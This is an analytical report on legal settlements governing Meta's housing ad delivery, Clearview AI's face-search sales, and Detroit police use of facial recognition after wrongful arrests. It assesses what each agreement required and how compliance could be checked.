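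There is no evidence that Meta did this. The figures also come from political advertisements, and housing campaigns may vary less in size. Guidehouse's results are mild evidence against it, since coverage was higher among advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions than in the group that included smaller ones. But a threshold of 1,000 is too low to show how a campaign with a million impressions fared. Guidehouse had each advertisement's impression count and could have compared the sizes of those that passed with the sizes of those that failed. The researchers recommend that future reviewers do so, and that future settlements set separate targets for small and large campaigns.

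### How far to trust the experiment

The weakest part of the study is its baseline. Only Meta knows the true eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of all advertisements that ran with the system on. This is partly circular, because it assumes that the system steers delivery towards the true ratios. However, the researchers could check their estimate against the voter lists. Meta could match some voters on each list to accounts more easily than others, and the matched voters were about 43% Black and 57% white, close to the estimated baseline of 42% and 58%.

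The two advertisements in each pair also went to different audiences, to stop them from bidding against each other, so they may have faced different competition. The researchers inferred from public statements that the housing label turns the system on. If the label changes anything else about delivery, their figures for reach and cost include that too. It is also uncertain whether the 12% extra cost of a $20 golf advertisement in one state would apply to a national estate agent. The main result on race is more reliable, since it pointed the same way in all 18 tests.

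The researchers also tested a simpler method, replacing one $20 campaign that used Meta's system with four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the large majority of 36 comparisons, the separate campaigns reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person, than Meta's system did. The loss of reach was therefore a result of Meta's design, and fairness did not require it.

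It is less clear whether the method could replace Meta's. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal numbers of impressions, and the method is designed to produce an even split rather than the eligible ratio in the judgment. Meta no longer lets housing advertisers target by race, so it would have to divide their campaigns for them using its own estimates of race. A company that openly set budgets by race might also be sued for it, which could be one reason to prefer a module that never receives anyone's race. The researchers present the method as proof that better designs exist. They also suggest a smaller change, which is to prevent the system from reducing the total number of impressions.

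In July 2025 Upturn published a plain-language version of the study to help legal advocates and enforcement agencies negotiate better terms in future cases. The judgment against Meta was then due to expire in less than a year.

### After June 27, 2026

The judgment almost certainly ended on June 27, 2026, the date the parties gave in a 2023 letter that Koeltl approved. Meta's duties and the court's power over them lasted only for the agreed term, so both would lapse without a filing unless a new order extended them. As of its last update in November 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record showed no docket entry after January 2023, and neither side appears to have announced an extension since that update.

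The public evidence of compliance stops well before the judgment ended. The U.S. Department of Justice lists five reports from Guidehouse on its web page about the case. The fifth covers the period to August 2024, and Guidehouse revised it that December. Five more reporting periods ended before the judgment did. Meta had to give the government a report for each, and Guidehouse had to check them, but the judgment did not require anyone to publish the results, and no later report seems to be public. Federal prosecutors last updated their own page, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, on January 24, 2025, four days after the change of administration. It is therefore not publicly known whether Meta met its targets during the judgment's last 22 months.

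When the targets were announced, the head of the department's civil rights division said that federal monitoring "should send a strong signal to other tech companies", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Other companies could follow that monitoring through public information for less than two years.

Meta has not said publicly whether it kept the system. Austin promised in December 2023 to post the reviewer's reports "on an ongoing basis", but as of July 2026 the page had not been updated since. There is reason to expect that the system survived, because Meta had built it into its ordinary auctions and extended it to categories and a country that the judgment did not cover. But it makes advertising more expensive, and it seems to have worked poorly wherever Meta was free to choose the settings.

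If Meta has switched the system off or weakened it since June, it has not violated the judgment. The government gave up its claims over what Meta did before the deal and promised not to sue over related matters while the deal lasted. It can now sue over Meta's current conduct, but it would have to prove discrimination from the beginning, without reports every four months to work from.

An outsider could still check whether the system is running by repeating part of the North Carolina experiment. If a hair advertisement with a housing label now goes to Black users about 60% of the time instead of 43%, the system is probably off.

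## Clearview AI and the limits on selling face searches, 2020 to 2027

The housing judgment required Meta to change how its software behaved. In May 2022 an Illinois court entered an order against Clearview AI, a New York start-up. The order restricts who may use the company's software but leaves the software itself mostly unchanged. Judge David Hamilton (2026), in *In re: Clearview AI*, described the product as "a search engine for faces".

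Clearview copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and converts each face into a facial vector, a numerical template like those Facebook used. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger, and the software compares vectors to find other photographs of the same person. Each result links to the web page it came from, which may reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics.

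Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview AI in 2017. Its database quickly grew to three billion images and held about ten billion by October 2021, according to the federal district court in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (N.D. Ill. 2025). *The New York Times* exposed the business in January 2020. Clearview's customers then included police departments and private firms, and it had not asked the people in the photographs for consent.

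### A privacy law that exempts the police

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. A company must get a person's written consent before collecting such data, and it may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it. People whose data a company mishandles can sue without waiting for a state official to act. They can seek an injunction and damages of at least $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

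The law firm Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that each person can now recover only once, rather than once for every scan, even in cases that were pending when the legislature changed the rule. The sums can still ruin a small company. Clearview was worth an estimated $225 million in January 2024, and 225,000 Illinois residents with $1,000 each would have used that up. (The Illinois Supreme Court has not settled whether judges must award the full amount.)

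Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act exempts state and local government, so nobody can use it to stop the Illinois police from running face searches. On May 28, 2020, the ACLU, its Illinois branch and four other groups sued Clearview instead. One of them, Mujeres Latinas en Acción, works with survivors of domestic violence, who have reason to fear a tool that can identify them from a photo. The groups wanted Clearview to delete the face data it had gathered from Illinois residents without consent and to stop collecting more, and they did not ask for damages.

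According to George Washington University's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, Clearview argued that Illinois courts had no jurisdiction over it, that the Act did not apply to conduct in other states or to photographs, and that the First Amendment protected its work. In August 2021, the court refused to dismiss the case.

The Act also exempts contractors working for state and local agencies, and Clearview filed a counterclaim based on that exemption. If the judge had accepted it, the groups could have won a ban on sales to private customers but failed to stop sales to the police. In the settlement, Clearview gave up the exemption in Illinois for five years. In ASIS International's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI's Overall Business*, Don Zoufal, a legal adviser to the Illinois Association of Chiefs of Police, pointed out that the ACLU could not have achieved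 this by suing the state government.

Suing the supplier is also efficient, since one order cuts off every police department in Illinois from Clearview. But the departments made no commitments, and the order would not stop them from buying face searches from one of Clearview's competitors.

### What Clearview agreed to

The two sides signed the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* on May 4, 2022, and Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson issued her order, the ACLU's *Signed consent order* (2022), on May 11. The order contains only the bans on giving customers access. The duties to delete data, filter photographs and run an opt-out program are in the agreement, which the court kept the power to enforce. Clearview would therefore violate a court order if it broke one of the bans, but if it failed in one of the other duties, the judge would probably have to order compliance before she could punish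 anyone for contempt.

The best-known term permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies and individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States, whether they pay or not. Clearview may still serve a private customer if it follows the Act's consent rules or if one of the Act's exemptions applies, such as the one for financial institutions. The ban covers only the database, so Clearview may sell its matching software to a company that supplies its own photographs. The ban also ceases to apply if the law changes to allow private access to the database. A federal statute that overrode state biometric laws could therefore end the injunction, although the ACLU could oppose a request to dissolve it.

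For five years, Clearview may not give access to any state or local agency in Illinois, including the police, or to contractors working for them there. It also may not serve private companies in Illinois during that time, even if they would normally be exempt. The agreement states more than once that these restrictions do not limit sales to federal agencies, "even those in Illinois", or to government agencies in other states.

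The wording also leaves open whether the order covers sharing search results. Clearview is barred from granting access to the Chicago police, but an officer in Indiana who has an account could run a photograph for a Chicago detective and email back the results. That would not obviously count as Clearview granting the detective access, and the order does not bind either officer. The Clearview agreement has no equivalent of the Memphis decree's clause on partner agencies.

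Clearview used to offer free trials directly to individual police officers. The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* says the company will no longer do this without the knowledge or approval of the officers' employers. The agreement itself does not mention trials or approval, but prohibits access for a government employee "who is not acting in their official capacity". An officer in Ohio who signs up without telling a supervisor, but uses the account to investigate a real burglary, could plausibly claim to be acting in an official capacity.

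Clearview also agreed to delete the facial vectors it had made before it stopped serving private customers. The deletion achieves little because Clearview may compute the vectors again from the same photographs when an exemption applies or it has consent. The plaintiffs acknowledged in the agreement that Clearview "will re-create or already has recreated" them. Unlike the FTC's model deletion orders, the agreement does not require Clearview to destroy its matching software.

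Clearview could not delete the old vectors immediately because other lawsuits required it to preserve evidence. It promised not to use them in the meantime and to delete them within 14 days after those obligations ended. One of those lawsuits is open again, so the old vectors may well still exist.

Clearview has fought harder against deletion in Britain, where the privacy regulator has fined it. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company argued an order to delete data could end its business. The Illinois clause did not pose that danger, because Clearview could rebuild what it deleted.

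The last two terms affect what every customer sees, including federal agents. Under the first, Illinois residents can ask Clearview to block their faces. Edelson's *Illinois Residents*, a guide from the law firm that represented the plaintiffs with the ACLU, explains that residents confirm that they live in Illinois, give an email address and upload a photograph. Clearview does not ask for a name or an identity document. It uses the photograph to find the person's other pictures and keep them out of search results. It must also try to avoid collecting new ones.

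This right has no expiry date, though a change in the law could alter it. To use it, people must know that Clearview exists and send it a picture of their face. Clearview paid $50,000 for advertisements about the form, which is less than half a cent for each of the state's more than 12 million residents. The agreement does not require the company to disclose how many people have used the form or how often the blocking fails.

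The second of these terms required Clearview to keep filtering out photographs from Illinois for five years. Clearview must remove a picture from search results if its location data shows that it was taken or uploaded in Illinois. Many online photographs carry no such data. The filter also depends on where the picture comes from rather than where the person lives, so photographs of a Chicago resident taken and uploaded in Florida remain searchable.

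### A big win for both sides

The ACLU called the deal a "big win", and its lawyer Nathan Freed Wessler said Clearview could no longer treat people's biometric identifiers as "an unrestricted source of profit". Clearview's lawyers told Business Insider that the deal was a "huge win" for the company and required no material changes to its business model. In a press release reposted in Jotup's *Clearview AI Settles ACLU Illinois Lawsuit Confirming Continuity of Business*, the company likewise said the deal required no material changes to its sales to government agencies.

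These accounts are compatible. The deletion clause refers to the time before Clearview "ceased" serving private customers, so the company had already given up that business when it signed. Clearview had also told the court in 2020 that it had ended its conduct in Illinois. The settlement changed little about what Clearview was selling in May 2022. It was valuable because it prevented the company from going back to shops, landlords and wealthy individuals when it needed money. Meta's voluntary correction of job and credit advertisements was weak, which suggests that a binding promise is worth having even when it only requires what a company already does.

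The ACLU's strongest claim, that the deal protects people nationwide, is true for private searches, so a stalker in Texas should not be able to get a Clearview account. Government searches were the core of Clearview's business, and the deal changed the rules for those only in Illinois and only for five years. Clearview paid the plaintiffs' lawyers $250,000 and admitted no wrongdoing.

In return, the six groups promised never to sue Clearview over the same business practices, as long as it keeps to the deal. Other people kept their right to sue.

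### How anyone would discover a breach

The agreement does not provide for a monitor or audits, and Clearview does not have to report to the court or give the plaintiffs a list of its customers. Only the parties can enforce the agreement, so a resident who learns that a local police department has an account would have to persuade one of the six groups to act.

The agreement makes enforcement easier in one respect. Each group may go to court alone, and Clearview waived any argument that a group or its successor lacks the right to do so. The waiver rules out the kind of dispute over the plaintiff's identity that delayed the Memphis case.

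As of early December 2026, the ACLU's list of filings in the case ended with the consent order of May 2022. There is no sign of a motion to enforce the order or a public accusation that Clearview has broken it. Hamilton wrote in July 2026 that since the settlement, if not earlier, Clearview's only customers had been government agencies and their contractors. This is consistent with compliance, but Hamilton was describing the background to another dispute and had not inspected the company's accounts. A contract with an Illinois police department would probably appear in public spending records, but a free account might not. If Clearview failed to block a photograph, only the person who ran the search would see it.

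It is even harder to establish whether federal agents or police from other states have used Clearview on Illinois residents. Federal use is continuing. A July 2026 report in *clearview*, Cushing and Masnick's collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, describes spending on Clearview by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and a leaked document showing that officials across ICE had access to facial recognition apps. In September, Kimery (2026) found in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs had been running Clearview for months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations, so even someone who watched federal purchasing notices closely would have learned of that use late.

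There appears to be no public record of a search for an identified Illinois resident in 2025 or 2026. Such searches have very probably happened, because Clearview's database is national and an agent with a stranger's photograph does not know where that person lives. But Clearview and its customers do not have to tell people they were searched for, and the agreement does not require anyone to count the searches. Some people later learn of a search because the police arrest them, occasionally by mistake.

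### What ends on May 11, 2027

The five-year terms all expire together. Clearview may then offer accounts to the Illinois police, again relying on the exemption for government contractors. It may also serve exempt private companies in the state and stop filtering out Illinois photographs. The table shows whom the order allows Clearview to serve.

| Customer | Until May 11, 2027 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
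| A shop in Texas | Only by following the consent rules | The same |
| A bank in Texas | If it qualifies for the Act's exemption | The same |
| A bank in Chicago | No | If it qualifies for the exemption |
| The Chicago police | No | Yes |
| Police in Indiana | Yes | Yes |
| Federal agents in Chicago | Yes | Yes |

The six groups' promise not to sue continues after the police ban ends, and they may ask the judge to relax that promise only if a material change in the law has restricted Clearview's sales to Illinois agencies. The agreement has no procedure for extending the ban if the police still want the product or the technology has become more powerful. Unless Clearview agrees to an extension, the state legislature and police departments will then decide whether police can use the product.

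The opt-out form will then be the only remaining term that limits what the police can find about people in Illinois, and it will protect only those who have used it.

### Paying the victims with a share of the company

The exposé of January 2020 also led to class actions. A judicial panel sent eleven of them to Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the federal court in Chicago. The class included practically everyone in the United States whose face Clearview had collected, but the company could not pay them much. Wayne Andersen, the retired judge who mediated the settlement talks, doubted that Clearview could afford to finish a trial. Some lenders also had first claim on its technology if it went bankrupt.

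The parties therefore agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in Clearview, about $51.75 million at the January 2024 estimate. The class would be paid if the company went public or was sold. Before then, a court-appointed settlement master, the retired magistrate judge Sidney Schenkier, could sell the stake or, by the end of September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. Each claimant from Illinois would receive ten shares of the fund, those from California, New York or Virginia would each receive five, and all others would each receive one.

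The lawyers were to receive 39.1% of the settlement. At its estimated value, that would have left about $31.5 million for an expected 65,000 to 125,000 claimants, or between $250 and $485 each on average, before other costs. The settlement contained no terms governing Clearview's conduct.

The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the settlement in December 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *States Granted Leave to Oppose Clearview AI Privacy Settlement* (2024), they wrote that it had "severe flaws" and did not meaningfully redress the harm. They wanted an injunction limiting what Clearview could do in future, and warned that the class might never be paid. One class member, identified as Lee in Coleman's opinion, also objected, saying, "I don't care if Clearview goes bankrupt." Lee wanted the company's conduct to stop and had no interest in a tiny share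 of the profits from it.

Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025 and answered the objections in an opinion that May. She reasoned that a settlement can be fair without giving plaintiffs everything they want, and that its terms should reflect what they could have won at trial. Only the Illinois Act dealt directly with biometric data, and it could not support a nationwide injunction. The ACLU had already obtained most of what the Act could provide, so she thought further relief under it would be "a null set". She added that the objectors had not identified a law that Clearview was still breaking.

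Coleman also thought that legislatures should decide how to regulate face searches. By then, without any order from her, Clearview had extended its opt-out program from Illinois to eleven other states because they had passed data protection laws. She noted that the attorneys general did not want to stop the police from using the database.

Her answer is persuasive about what the law allowed her to demand, but less so about the deal's incentives, because the class would have earned more as Clearview sold more face searches. If Schenkier had taken the share of revenue in September 2027, it would have included any new sales to the Illinois police after the ban lapsed in May, and Illinois residents would have profited from searches that could include their own faces.

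The attorneys general repeated their objection on appeal. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits* describes a compromise they proposed, which would have let everyone in the country opt out. This was a modest demand, since Clearview already ran an opt-out program in twelve states.

On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit cancelled the approval, but for another reason. Everyone who had agreed to the deal for the class came from one of the four favoured states, so nobody had represented the people who would receive a single share. Hamilton, writing for the court, also saw a potential "red flag" in how the lead lawyers had obtained consent. All eight original representatives had refused the settlement, and the lawyers had replaced them with four others.

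The court sided with Coleman on the question that most concerned the attorneys general. Hamilton found that neither the lack of an injunction nor the use of a stake in the company made the deal unfair in itself. Clearview was unlikely to agree to give up its business model, and a trial might have used up its money. He also wrote that the ACLU's settlement had "blunted" the class's strongest claims for an injunction.

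The ACLU's announcement of the 2022 order did not mention this drawback. Six organizations negotiated terms that did not restrict federal agencies or most police forces. Four years later, those terms made it harder for millions of other people to argue that a settlement without any conduct terms was inadequate. The groups could reasonably reply that the Illinois Act would not have supported much broader restrictions, and that without their order the class would have had no limits on private sales.

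The parties in the class action may now negotiate again, and any new deal could include conduct terms. Some plaintiffs are relying on other laws. In April 2025 Vermont refiled a suit under its consumer protection statute, according to the Vermont Attorney General's *Attorney General Clark Refiles Lawsuit Against Clearview AI* (2025). In California, another group has sued Clearview under the state's constitution and privacy laws, in a complaint that also names four law enforcement agencies. As of 2025, the court had scheduled a jury trial for March 1, 2027, ten weeks before Clearview may do business with Illinois police again.

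## Police use of facial recognition, number plates and predictive lists, 2022 to 2026

The Clearview order limits which police forces can buy face searches from one company. A settlement agreement that Detroit accepted in June 2024 lets its police keep running face searches but restricts what they can do with a match.

The plaintiff, Robert Williams, is a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, this was the first publicly reported case of a false face match leading to a wrongful arrest. Detroit police made 115 facial recognition search requests in 2020 and nine in 2025. The settlement probably caused some of this fall, but most of it came before a judge signed the agreement.

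### How a false match led to an arrest

On October 2, 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. He spent two minutes inside, mostly with his back to the cameras, though a salesperson spoke to him face to face for about 25 seconds. The account of what happened next is Williams's side of the story, taken from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). But James Craig, then the police chief, publicly accepted much of it and called the detective's work "sloppy".

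In March 2019 a detective chose a dark, blurry still from the security video. The man's cap hid part of his face. A Detroit analyst forwarded the still to the Michigan State Police, who ran the search and sent back Williams's name. The software had matched the still to his expired driving licence. The state also had a newer licence photograph of him, but the software did not return it as a likely match. The state warned in its report that the match was not a positive identification. The report did not list the other candidates or give the software's confidence score, and nobody in Detroit asked for either.

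Detective Donald Bussa, who took over the case in May, tried to show photographs to people who had been in the store, but Shinola did not want to force its employees to appear in court. Bussa turned to Katherine Johnston, a security contractor who had only watched the video. Another detective told her that facial recognition had already found a match. She compared six photographs with a still from the video while Bussa stood a few feet away, and she picked Williams.

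Bussa wrote a request for an arrest warrant the same day, stating that facial recognition had produced a "hit" and that Johnston had chosen Williams. The request omitted the fact that she had never seen the thief, the poor quality of the image and the expired licence. A sergeant from the timekeeping office with no investigative experience approved the request, and a magistrate authorized the warrant in August. The following January, officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

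The lineup added almost nothing to the evidence from the match. A face search picks out people who look like the suspect from a very large collection of photographs. If the police place one of those people in a lineup with five others, a witness will tend to choose the lookalike, guilty or not. The match and the lineup then count as two pieces of evidence, although both rest on the same resemblance. Johnston's choice was even weaker evidence, because she was repeating the software's comparison by eye.

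### Why the first policy was not enough

Detroit adopted its first full policy on facial recognition in September 2019, less than a month after the magistrate authorized the warrant. According to BridgeDetroit, a local news site, officers could search only in cases of violent crime or home invasion, could not search live video, and could not arrest someone based on a match alone. Shoplifting cases no longer qualified, but the policy did not apply to existing warrants, so officers arrested Williams based on a search that the department had since banned.

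In July 2020 Craig told the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, that the arrest would not have happened under the September policy. That was probably true of a shoplifting case, but in February 2023, with the policy still in force, officers arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking after another false match. She was eight months pregnant, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Detroit Police Department faces lawsuits over its use of facial recognition technology*.

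Carjacking counts as a violent crime, so the policy permitted the search. The victim had also picked Woodruff from a photo lineup, so the police could say they had not relied on the match alone. Officers could therefore satisfy the policy's central safeguard with a lineup that added no new evidence.

A third man, Michael Oliver, had gone through much the same process in 2019. Bussa was the detective in that case too. The person who viewed the photographs picked Oliver, whose arms are covered in tattoos, although the man in the video had none. Oliver spent three days in custody.

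### What the agreement requires

Williams sued in April 2021. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) ended the case on June 28, 2024, and Judge Laurie Michelson kept the power to enforce the attached agreement for four years. The city paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The city did not admit liability, although its chief lawyer had told the Board in 2020 that "we would be conceding liability".

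Most of the conduct terms are in two revised chapters of the police manual, one on facial recognition and one on lineups. The table compares them with what happened to Williams.

| What happened to Williams | Rule attached to the 2024 agreement |
|---|---|
| A detective submitted a dark, blurry still | An analyst must describe the image's quality and reject an unsuitable one |
| The match led straight to a lineup | A supervisor must first make sure there is independent, reliable evidence against the suspect |
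| Johnston had seen only the video | Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup |
| Johnston knew about the match, and Bussa was in the room | The officer showing the photographs must not know who the suspect is, and nobody may tell the witness about facial recognition |
| The warrant rested on the match and the lineup | An arrest or warrant request needs further independent, reliable evidence |
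| A timekeeping sergeant approved the request | Two commanding officers must approve in writing |
| The magistrate did not learn how weak the match was | The report on the match must accompany the warrant request |

The most important change closes the gap in the 2019 policy. A match alone can no longer justify a lineup, and a match plus a lineup can no longer justify an arrest. If this rule had applied to Williams, Bussa would have needed other evidence pointing to him, such as phone records placing him near the store. No such evidence existed, because Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time.

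The agreement does not define "independent reliable evidence", but the manual gives examples, including DNA, phone data and a timeline of events. Before the settlement, Police Chief James White said that there must be reason to believe the suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime. Thousands of people may have had the opportunity to rob someone on a city street. If a detective treated living nearby as independent evidence, Williams's lawyers could object, but the city might argue that there was a fair ground of doubt about what the term required.

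The disclosure rules address gaps in what the magistrate was told. The police must now reveal the original image, any changes they made to it and any features that make a match less reliable. They must also give the date of the matched photograph and of every other photograph of that person in the database. With that information, the magistrate could have asked why the software had matched an old picture of Williams but not a new one.

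Williams had complained that the state's report gave no confidence score and did not show the other candidates. Detroit's new form states how many images the search returned, but it has no space for the score or the other faces. If the police use facial recognition at any stage of a case that leads to charges, they must give their reports to the prosecutor. They do not have to give them to the accused, who depends on the prosecutor to pass them on.

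The case concerned training as well as the software's error. According to the complaint, Detroit had closed its school for new detectives for at least three years, and Bussa had received no training in lineups, warrants or facial recognition. Under the agreement, the department had one year to train the detectives and supervisors in every precinct unit that uses the technology. They must learn, among other things, that studies have found it less accurate for people with darker skin. Analysts must reject search requests from any officer who does not confirm having completed the training.

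### The audit nobody outside has seen

Because the 2019 policy had left old warrants untouched, the agreement also required the department's own Civil Rights Division to audit past cases. The division had 180 days, or until about the end of 2024, to examine every case from February 22, 2017 to August 10, 2023 in which a face match had preceded an arrest or a warrant. For each case, the auditors had to record whether the police had held a lineup and what independent evidence they had. If the auditors found no independent evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor.

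When BridgeDetroit asked about the audit in spring 2026, a spokesperson confirmed that the department had completed it but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. The agreement does not require the department to publish the findings, or to send them to the judge, Williams's lawyers or the people whose arrests the audit examined. The public therefore does not know how many arrests lacked independent evidence, or whether any prosecutor reopened a case.

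The department also told BridgeDetroit that it had no data on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest or conviction. That seems inconsistent with a completed audit, whose first task was to identify every arrest and warrant that followed a match over more than six years. The press office may not have known what the auditors had compiled, or the auditors may have examined the cases without producing totals. Williams could ask Michelson to order an explanation if he had reason to think the audit fell short of the agreement, but he would probably need to see the audit to find such a reason.

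### What can change before 2028, and what can change after

The police may ask the Board to approve changes to either chapter of the manual, and they must send each proposal to the ACLU's legal fund in Michigan. Until June 28, 2028, however, they may not propose or make a change that weakens protections added or altered since Williams filed his lawsuit in April 2021. This restriction covers the rules on lineups, independent evidence and commanders' approval. The Board's approval would not excuse a breach.

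The start date matters because several of Detroit's broadest limits are older than the lawsuit. In 2019, the city banned searches of live video and restricted searches to violent crimes and home invasions. Unless the police later changed the wording of those limits, the promise not to weaken the rules does not seem to cover them. The department could ask the Board for permission to scan live street cameras, and the agreement would guarantee the ACLU's legal fund only a copy of the proposal.

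The court's power to enforce the agreement ends in June 2028, along with the promise not to weaken the newer rules and the duty to follow the training programme. The manual's rules will remain police policy after that date until the department proposes a change and the Board agrees. The city's general promise to "implement and enforce" the manual has no end date, so Williams might still be able to sue over a breach in state court. But that promise would be of little use once the Board had lawfully approved a weaker manual.

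### Did the settlement reduce the searches?

The department ran nine searches in 2025, down from 28 in 2024 and 91% fewer than in 2023, according to figures it gave BridgeDetroit. It credits the stricter rules, which it says it implemented in August 2024. Ramis Wadood, a lawyer for the ACLU, also said the rules were "having the intended impact".

The weekly counts that the police publish complicate the picture. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2023) for late June lists 69 searches since January. By mid-October the department had reported 92. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2024) for late February lists six in the first eight weeks of 2024. The table combines these counts with the annual totals.

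| Period | Searches | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2020 | 115 | 2.2 |
| January 1 to June 25, 2023 | 69 | 2.7 |
| June 26 to October 15, 2023 | 23 | 1.4 |
| January 1 to February 25, 2024 | 6 | 0.8 |
| February 26 to December 31, 2024 | 22 | 0.5 |
| January 1 to December 28, 2025 | 9 | 0.2 |

About three quarters of the fall in the weekly rate between early 2023 and 2025 had occurred by February 2024, four months before the settlement. Six searches are too few for a precise estimate, but the decline had clearly begun in 2023.

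The 2019 policy does not explain the change in the search rate, because the police searched more often in early 2023 than in 2020, and the policy was in force in both years. Spending does not explain it either. The department says it has spent nothing on facial recognition since 2022, after spending about $2.4 million in earlier years, yet the highest rate in the table comes after the spending stopped. Detroit's analysts could still use the state police's system.

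Publicity fits the timing better, since Woodruff's case became national news in August 2023 and White announced new policies that month. The rate from late June to mid-October was about half that of the previous six months, though it is unclear from the figures whether the drop began before or after the announcement.

Williams's lawsuit also had an effect before it ended, as the police began to follow parts of the settlement while they were still negotiating it. Michelson referred the case to another judge for a settlement conference in June 2023. The form for reporting matches that the parties later attached to their agreement has a revision date of December 6, 2023. In the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2024), a presentation to the Board that March, White described several of the eventual terms as existing practice, including corroborating evidence, approval by two commanders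 and lineups run by an officer who does not know who the suspect is.

The agreement may explain much of the later fall, from 0.5 searches a week to 0.2. Detectives used to be able to use a match to arrange a lineup, and the lineup to get a warrant. The agreement now requires other evidence for either step, and a case with enough other evidence may not need a face search. The settlement also means that the earlier decline does not depend on the next police chief's goodwill, at least until 2028.

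### Fewer leads as well

According to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025), only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. About 60% of searches produced a possible match in 2020, and 40% did in 2023, up to mid-October. Nine searches are too few to establish why the rate fell. Analysts may be rejecting doubtful matches more often, or detectives may now use the technology only when the image is poor and they have run out of better methods.

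All nine searches involved Black men. Three were in murder cases, three in robbery cases and three in assault cases. In 2023, up to mid-October, 88 of 92 searches had involved Black people. The agreement has greatly reduced the number of Black residents at risk of a false match, but almost everyone still at risk is Black.

It is unknown how many more crimes have gone unsolved because the police run fewer searches. At the 2020 volume of searches and rate of matches, they would have had about 69 possible matches in 2025 instead of one. But a possible match may not lead to a correct arrest, and the department says it has no figures on arrests or convictions. Even when searches were more common, they affected few investigations. In BridgeDetroit's *What we know so far about Detroit’s controversial use of facial recognition*, David Martin, a professor of urban studies, estimated that the number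 of searches in one earlier year equaled about 1% of the city's violent crimes. The department still calls the software useful, but Wadood thinks the police should not run any searches.

The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) for mid-February records no searches since the start of the year. At the 2025 rate, the police would have run about one search in those six and a half weeks, so the absence of searches does not show that they have stopped using the technology.

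### What the weekly reports leave out

The agreement did not create a monitor. The police report to the Board every week on the number of searches, the crimes involved and the leads produced, and they must also submit an annual evaluation. These reports make Detroit's use of facial recognition much more visible than Clearview's customer list. They also include the number of searches that violated policy, which was zero in every report cited here.

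A zero in that column is weak evidence of compliance. The report for October 2023 listed no violations since January, although the police had arrested Woodruff that February. Her case probably did not count as a violation because the search itself was within the rules, and the harm came from what officers did with the result. The weekly reports do not record whether a lead was followed by a lineup or an arrest, or what other evidence the detective had, so they cannot show whether the police are complying with the most important terms of the 2024 agreement.

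A prosecutor or defence lawyer could notice a breach by reading the report attached to the warrant. But someone arrested in breach of the agreement would have to take the matter to Williams and his lawyers or file a separate lawsuit.

It can be difficult even to establish that a search took place, as a later dispute shows. A woman named Crutchfield sued the Detroit police, saying an officer had told her that facial recognition had matched her to a suspect. Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest* notes that the media reports repeating her claim included no corroboration.

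### Searches run through another agency

Officers can easily avoid a limit on their own force if they can ask another force to run the search. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, two cities that had banned police face searches, had asked neighbouring agencies to run them. The same could happen in Detroit, since the state police ran the search that led to Williams's arrest.

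Under the 2024 rules, Detroit's analysts search a state collection that includes mugshots. If they need more, they can ask the state police to search the state's database, but a supervisor must approve the request. The tool that local forces use searches only mugshots and arrest photographs, so a match to a driving licence, like the one that misidentified Williams, would now probably require such a request.

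Detroit told BridgeDetroit that its reports to the Board include searches by the state police. To check this, BridgeDetroit asked the state police how many searches Detroit had requested since 2020. The state police said producing the records would cost $1,000. BridgeDetroit narrowed its request and was still waiting for an answer in April 2026, so the police department remains the only source for the figure of nine searches in 2025.

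An unreported search would make the official count wrong, but detectives would still have to follow the rules on evidence, which apply to any facial recognition lead, no matter who ran the software. If a suburban officer emailed a name to a Detroit detective, the detective would need independent evidence before holding a lineup. The Clearview order puts no such duty on the police in Illinois. The weakness of Detroit's rules is that the detective might not record where the name came from.

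The agreement does not bind other Michigan police forces that use the state's system. A suburban force using the same software can still repeat Detroit's 2019 mistake unless its own policy or a court stops it.

### Number plates in Marin County

Automated number-plate readers photograph passing cars and record where and when each one appeared, so agencies that receive the records can use them to trace a driver's movements. In October 2021 three residents of Marin County, north of San Francisco, sued the sheriff for sharing plate records with hundreds of agencies outside California and with federal immigration authorities. The ACLU's California branches and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, represented them. In 2022 the sheriff settled and agreed to stop sharing the data with federal agencies and with police in other states.

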